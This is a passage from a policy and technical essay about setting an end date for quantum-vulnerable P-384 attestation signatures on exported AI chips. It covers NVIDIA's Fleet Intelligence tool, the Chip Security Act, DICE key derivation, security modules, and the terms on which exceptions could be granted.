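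The threat of losing future supplies may be more effective. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US company with a hub in Malaysia. He worried that new export rules would slow down honest customers, but said that if promising to use the tool would help them get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". This is one salesman's reaction, but other companies that depend on regular shipments may well reason the same way.

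People who never apply for a licence are harder to influence. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The final users of those chips have no approval to lose, but the companies that bought them legally and passed them on do, because they may have to show where the chips went. An end date would at least stop those companies from using forged signatures to account for chips they no longer have.

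### Manufacturers that would strand their own customers

NVIDIA sells the chips and runs the service that would reject them. If it stopped accepting P-384 in 2031, companies that had bought GPUs in 2028 would have good reason to complain, and some might demand compensation. Some would also need new GPUs, which NVIDIA could sell them. Outsiders could therefore suspect the company of delaying the cutoff to please customers or rushing it to increase sales.

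Browser makers had an easier choice because most of the burden fell on other people. Google did take on a large burden when it set a date for retiring P-256, which suggests that a company can act promptly even when its own work is affected. But nobody can renew a GPU's identity key the way site owners routinely renew their certificates.

The conflict will matter more if attestation becomes part of export compliance. According to Martin, NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify its products' location and identity, and the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not given a start date for the new requirement. Once the requirement begins, a US official who accepts the tool's results also accepts NVIDIA's judgement about which signatures are still good enough.

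An independent board could set the date when old attestations stop counting for every manufacturer, and NVIDIA's service would apply it. Alternatively, governments could collect the original evidence from each chip and run their own verifiers. They would still need reference values from NVIDIA, but they could reject old signatures without asking the company.

### States with their own verifiers

A government that runs its own verifier can choose when to stop accepting an old signature algorithm. Suppose two countries agree to limit their largest AI systems and check each other's data centres through chip attestations. If one stops accepting P-384 signatures in 2031, the other can no longer deceive it by forging them. But if the other keeps accepting them until 2035, the two will have unequal burdens for four years. The first country will want visits or new hardware in place of the old signatures,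 and the second may call this a change to the agreement. It would be easier to write a common date into the agreement at the start.

The countries would also have to agree on a replacement, and even the NSA and Germany's security agency differ over SLH-DSA. China's own signature standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves and will also need replacing. In 2025 South Korea selected two post-quantum signature schemes from its own national competition. A government may fear that an algorithm recommended by a rival has a hidden flaw that the rival knows about. The US government's decision not to describe the weaknesses found in 2026 will not ease that fear.

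Chips could sign with two post-quantum algorithms, one chosen by each side. Each verifier would require the algorithm its own government trusts and ignore the other. Neither verifier would then rely on the algorithm it considers weaker, as it might if it accepted either signature. Signing twice would take more space and time on the chip, particularly with SLH-DSA, whose signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes.

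Some governments distrust remote checks on foreign chips. Tom's Hardware reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to answer questions about its verification functions. Such a government may see a foreign company's power to reject the country's chips as a means of pressure. It could respond by running a verifier that never rejects them, but that would satisfy only its own officials.

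### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to creating a large official use for chip attestations. It would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

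Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to include it with two other export-control bills. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

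Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that his was the last approval needed and that the combined text could appear within days. The details might still change before then.

The March version of the Chip Security Act doesn't prescribe one technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Commerce would decide which of roughly four options to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, location signals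 from the chip and "company attestations". These attestations are presumably companies' statements about their chips, not signatures made by the chips.

Rehman, who is not a lawyer, found that the committee had loosened most of the time limits in the original bill.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
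| Require reports of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the act became law in December 2026, Commerce could take until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and until December 2030 to require them. NIST currently plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves the following month. A chip exported in December 2030 and used for six years would still be in service at the end of 2036, a year after NIST plans to disallow those signatures. Commerce would therefore have good reason to specify post-quantum signatures for any mechanism it requires then.

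The act would not require old attestations to stop counting. The provisions that Rehman quotes don't mention signature algorithms, keys or any date after which a mechanism stops counting. The first requirement covers techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, which could easily include P-384. It also applies to chips when they are exported or transferred, so it is more like a date to stop issuing attestations than a date to stop accepting them.

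One clause might give Commerce a way to set a date anyway. The department would have to write a rule requiring reports whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. In that rule, it could state that an attestation signed only with elliptic curves no longer counts as confirmation after a certain date. The owner would then have to prove the chip's location another way or explain why that was impossible. This reading is an inference from the quoted text, and a court might not accept it. The clause also allows reasonable time to repair a mechanism, but that helps little if the chip's key is permanent.

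Industry's main objection is that the tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, replied in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately they could do it. Newsroom America notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. NVIDIA's announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable but doesn't show that the tool would stop a determined smuggler.

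Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check, including inspections by video and inventory software. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed signals from the chip met all four criteria. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The signals still have serious limits, including an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News.

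This result makes the missing date more important. An inspector who visits a data centre can at least count the chips, but the timing of a reply shows only how far away it came from. If Commerce follows CSET's advice on cost, it will therefore rely on the method that depends most on a trustworthy signature.

Rehman, by contrast, wants stricter checks. She wants inspections at random times, since owners who know the schedule could move chips before the inspectors arrive. She also wants Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which the March version allows but doesn't require. This register would also help enforce an end date, because officials could see which operators had chips whose signatures would soon stop being accepted.

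Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Under such a law, rejecting an old signature could make a working chip unusable.

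## What becomes of chips that cannot meet the date?

A chip that can't produce a post-quantum attestation by the date will usually keep working, but verifiers will no longer accept its signatures. A firmware update could give some chips a new signing key in time, depending on which secrets the manufacturer put in them years earlier. NVIDIA has not published enough about its GPUs to show which of them could be updated this way. Chips that can't be updated would need an added security module, physical inspections or replacement.

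Chips are much more expensive to replace than website certificates, which most owners could renew free when browsers rejected SHA-1. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) puts the US price of an eight-GPU NVIDIA B300 server at about $550,000, or nearly $69,000 per GPU. Replacing a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost about $690 million. The owner would have to buy new GPUs eventually, so the date only brings that cost forward. If the date shortened the average chip's service life by 25%, as in the earlier example, the loss would be about $17,000 per GPU. Most owners would not accept even that loss, because a GPU without a valid attestation can still do most kinds of work.

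### Deriving a new key inside the chip

Firmware can add the ML-DSA algorithm to a chip that has enough memory, but the chip also needs a private key that nobody else can calculate. That key could come from DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme for producing keys in layers.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes the steps. The factory gives each chip a random secret, U, of at least 256 bits. When the chip starts, its permanent boot code computes H₁, a hash of the first firmware and its settings. It then derives a new secret for that firmware:

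C₁ = KDF(U, H₁)

A key derivation function (KDF) works in one direction only, so someone who learns C₁ can't work out U. The boot code locks U until the next start and passes C₁ to the firmware, which derives C₂ = KDF(C₁, H₂) for the next program, and so on. Each layer turns its secret into a signing key and certifies the key of the layer after it. Changing the first firmware changes H₁, and therefore C₁ and every later key.

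The same secret can produce an elliptic-curve key or an ML-DSA key. Shor's algorithm can't invert the key derivation function, so a forger who has calculated the chip's old key still can't find the secret or calculate the new key.

This protection disappears if the chip's only secret is a finished P-384 private key. Firmware could derive an ML-DSA key from it, but a forger who had calculated the P-384 key could repeat the derivation. NVIDIA says it burns the H100's identity key into fuses, and it has not described any other secret that new firmware could use. The H100 regenerates its attestation key at every full reset, which presumably involves a secret, but that secret may be the identity key. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a DICE chain for a network processor, which makes that product a better candidate, though it doesn't explain how the device stores its secret.

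Even on a suitable chip, updated firmware can't read U, because the boot code has already locked it. Google suggests two alternatives for existing hardware:

- The firmware can treat C₁ as its own starting secret. The manufacturer then can't change that firmware without changing the key and having to certify it again.
- The firmware can use a secret in separate storage, which it reads early in each start and then locks. The manufacturer can update the firmware later without changing the key.

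The new key also needs protection while the chip uses it. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) warn in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* that ML-DSA is susceptible to side-channel attacks, which infer a key from clues such as a chip's power use. New chips can include hardware defences against these attacks, but an old chip would have to rely on careful programming.

### Firmware checks that still use old signatures

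An attacker who can forge firmware signatures may be able to steal the new key. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a security processor on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs starts from read-only memory and checks the next firmware with a 3,072-bit RSA signature. Someone with a large quantum computer and access to a GPU could forge this signature for malicious firmware and load it.

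If the new key comes from C₁, the malicious firmware can't produce the certified key, because its hash is different and it therefore receives a different secret. If the key comes from separate storage, the malicious firmware can read the secret and send it to the attacker. The first method is safer for export checks, where the GPU's owner may be the attacker. But it needs boot code that already supports DICE, and a bug in the frozen firmware would force the manufacturer to certify every affected chip again.

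Microcontrollers have a similar problem. The manufacturer Espressif (2026) describes a start-up process in which a small program called a bootloader checks the main software with both ML-DSA and ECDSA. The chip's permanent code still checks the bootloader with an older signature. Anyone who can forge that older signature could replace the bootloader with one that skips the ML-DSA check.

### Certifying the new key

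A secure key doesn't by itself show what hardware it belongs to. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026) describes an experimental avionics system that keeps ML-DSA keys inside programmable logic, where the main processor can't read them. An attack program with full control of the processor found no secrets. Yet a remote verifier has no evidence that a key came from the genuine design, because a compromised processor could load a different design.

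A GPU's manufacturer could supply that evidence by certifying the new key under a post-quantum root. It would first have to establish that the key belonged to the chip, ideally from a factory record. In one arrangement Google describes, the manufacturer stores a SHA-512 hash of each chip's public key and approves a certificate when one is requested later. If NVIDIA stored a hash of each new GPU's ML-DSA public key, it could certify those keys in 2031 without relying on P-384. The hashes for a million chips would take up 64 megabytes. However, the factory can record only keys that the chip can already produce, so this wouldn't help with GPUs already sold.

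Those GPUs would have to use the old key to authenticate the new one. The manufacturer would send a nonce, and the chip would sign it together with its ML-DSA public key, using its P-384 identity key. The manufacturer would then issue a post-quantum certificate. The signature would show that whoever held the P-384 key that day chose the new key, which must have been the chip if nobody could forge P-384 signatures yet. Otherwise, a forger may have enrolled their own key in the chip's name, and verifiers would go on accepting that key long after they had rejected P-384.

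Enrolment therefore needs its own deadline, well before the date on which verifiers reject the old signatures. The manufacturer should enrol only one new key per chip. If it receives a second request for the same chip with a different key, at least one of the requests is suspect, and somebody may have to visit the data centre.

CHIPS Alliance (2025) gives similar advice for Caliptra, an open-source security design for data centre chips. Owners of a Caliptra chip can add their own random data to its fuses to give it a second identity. CHIPS Alliance warns them not to rely on the factory identity alone when they register the second one, because an attacker may have stolen the factory secret. After that, they should no longer accept the factory identity as evidence for a replacement second identity unless the chip goes through the whole process again. For GPUs, a technician connected directly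 to the chip could provide the additional evidence, but this would require a visit to every site.

### Adding a security module

The owner of a GPU with no suitable secret could add a separate security module to the server, such as one of the latest Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release* reports that version 1.85 of the TPM specification includes ML-DSA. The server needs a place to connect the module, and the module needs some way to examine the GPU.

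NVIDIA already puts such modules on the switch trays of its GB200 racks. Each one covers two flash storage units that hold a component's software, so it can report on that software without a signature from the component. A similar module next to a GPU could show which firmware was in storage, but it could not prove that the GPU had run that firmware, or even that the GPU was the one in the inspector's records. If the module passed on the GPU's own P-384 report, it would be securely signing a report that a forger could have written.

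The module is also easier to deceive than a security processor inside the GPU. CHIPS Alliance says that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate module, for example by inserting a device into its wiring. An owner could also unplug the module and move it, so that a location check measured the distance to the module while the GPUs were in another country. A module is more useful to a customer who trusts the data centre's staff but worries about remote attackers. For export checks, inspectors would need to seal the module into the server and return to check the seals.

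An older module already on the board may be too limited to sign with ML-DSA. *Zirah* (2026) describes one whose largest storage slot holds 416 bytes, about a tenth the size of a private key for ML-DSA-65, the middle version of the algorithm. The key's 32-byte seed would fit, but the module can't do ML-DSA's calculations, so an ordinary microcontroller has to do the signing. On one test board that still had its factory protection settings, a debugger copied the key from the microcontroller's memory, and the copy produced valid signatures without the board.

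Outsiders may not be able to enrol a module without the manufacturer's help. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) says that its external modules don't support attestation certificates issued by others. BlueField-3 has extra slots for customers' certificates, but a new certificate doesn't make an old elliptic-curve key harder to break.

### What vendors supported in 2026

The standards are ahead of the hardware. SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's switch trays and network cards use for attestation, has included post-quantum signatures since version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and explains that a device can store up to eight certificate chains for each signature algorithm. The device can't use two signature algorithms in the same exchange, so a verifier would have to request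 two attestations to get both P-384 and ML-DSA signatures.

NVIDIA still documents its network devices with version 1.1 of SPDM. None of the eight commands in NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) installs a certificate, a feature that DMTF added in version 1.2. Verifiers could store the new certificates themselves, so the missing command doesn't rule out enrolling a new key, but NVIDIA would have to provide its own procedure.

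Caliptra is further along. Version 2.0, from July 2025, supports both P-384 and ML-DSA-87 in its certificates. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to the specification, and CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products. It lists none for NVIDIA's GPUs.

Buyers should check which version they are getting. AMD says that its EPYC 9006 server processors contain Caliptra but describes their post-quantum support as "LMS only". LMS suits firmware signing, so these processors probably still sign attestations with elliptic curves. Intel helped develop SPDM, but StorageNewsletter reports that Intel's chief architect for Xeon server processors described post-quantum resilience as a goal for "the coming years".

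### Chips with no upgrade

A chip still works after its attestation is rejected. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, confidential computing is a setting that can be changed without new firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation. An owner could turn it off and use the GPU for work that doesn't need an attestation, such as running a public model on public data. A rejected chip would become unusable only if another rule required a valid attestation for the chip to operate, as a licensing law might.

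Officials and customers would still have to decide how to treat the chip. The table compares four possible statuses.

| Status after the date | What the owner can do | What replaces the attestation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Use the chip for anything that doesn't require attestation | Nothing | Officials learn nothing about the chip |
| Accepted with inspection | Carry on as before | Visits, serial numbers and seals | Expensive, and shows little about what happens between visits |
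| Low-risk uses only | Use the chip for an approved list of tasks | Limits that inspectors can check from outside | The chip can't prove what it is running |
| Withdrawn | Return or destroy the chip | Proof of return or destruction | The owner may sell the chip secretly |

Treating old chips as unverified is enough for confidential computing, because customers with secrets to protect can move to newer chips. The cloud company could still rent the old chips to less demanding customers at a lower price.

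Export checks need something stricter. The most obvious substitute is inspection, in which an inspector can compare the chips' serial numbers with export records. But a visit shows less about computing than a genuine attestation does, because the inspector can't tell by looking at a GPU which firmware it ran last month.

Restricting a chip to low-risk uses raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agreement lets old GPUs run small models but not train large ones. Verifiers can't use the GPUs' own records to confirm compliance, because those records depend on the signature that verifiers no longer accept. A physical restriction would be easier to check. For example, the operator could remove the fast network cables that let thousands of GPUs train one model together, and an inspector could confirm that they were gone. The operator could reinstall the cables after the visit, so seals or unannounced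 inspections would still be needed.

Withdrawing the chips from use seems the most secure option but could make matters worse. Pan and colleagues report that B300 servers cost about $1 million in China, nearly twice the US price, even though NVIDIA says it doesn't support servers diverted there. Buyers evidently value the computing power even without the manufacturer's help, so an owner forced to retire thousands of GPUs could sell them to people who don't care about attestation. Officials should require withdrawal only if they can track the chips until someone destroys them or returns them to the manufacturer.

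A verifier could report these statuses without marking every old chip as failed. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* refers to a "CERTHOLD" status for the files of reference values that verifiers use. A similar label for chips could show an inspector that the signature algorithm had expired but that there was no sign of tampering.

### Terms for an exception

Some owners will ask for more time, as payment companies did when browsers rejected SHA-1 and the NSA's customers did when they sought waivers. An exception should let a chip keep its approval on the basis of some other check. Verifiers should not keep accepting the chip's P-384 attestations remotely, because a forger could then impersonate any chip with an exception, even one whose owner had good reasons for needing it.

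The earlier retirements suggest five conditions:

- **A named holder.** The exception should identify the owner and every chip it covers, so that nobody else can use it. A military site might keep its location secret but should still declare the number of chips.
- **Published reasons.** Other owners can then see whether the holder faces an unusual problem or simply started late.
- **An end date.** One year, with a single renewal, would give most owners time to buy replacements. In the earlier six-year example, a three-year exception from the end of 2031 would cover every remaining chip for the rest of its life.
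- **A substitute check.** The holder should pay for inspections or for an added module under an inspector's seal. If the check fails, the exception should end immediately.
- **A limit on the total.** For instance, the verifier could exempt no more than 2% of registered chips in the first year and 1% in the second.

These figures are illustrative. A regulator would need to know how many P-384 chips were still in use before choosing its own figures, which is another reason to keep a register of exported chips.

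Applications for exemptions should close about a year before the date. The regulator could then compare them, arrange inspections and refuse weak cases while applicants still had time to buy new hardware. If it accepted applications in the last month, it would have to choose between granting them all and cutting off chips it had no inspectors available to visit.

### Whether exceptions encourage delay

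An owner who expects an exception has less reason to prepare. Companies that replaced their chips on time would also have spent heavily while slower competitors kept their old ones. If enough owners waited, the regulator might have to raise its limit, and everyone would learn that the limit was negotiable.

But if a rule allows no exceptions, companies that cannot meet the date will push to move it. Symantec's failed request for more SHA-1 certificates would have relaxed the rule for every certificate authority. The later exceptions for payment terminals helped the companies that could not comply in time and left the rule unchanged for everyone else.

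The card industry exempted some terminals and still postponed its main deadline, so exceptions don't guarantee that a date will hold. They are most likely to help when only a small group can't comply. If most AI chips still sign with P-384 a year before the date, no reasonable limit on exceptions will cover them all, and the regulator will have to inspect on a very large scale or postpone.

A chip owner who must pay for regular inspections and appear on a public list to keep an exception has a reason to give up the exception early. If the fee is lower than the cost of replacing chips on time, owners will pay it and keep their old chips. The regulator could prevent this by raising the fee each quarter until buying new GPUs is cheaper.
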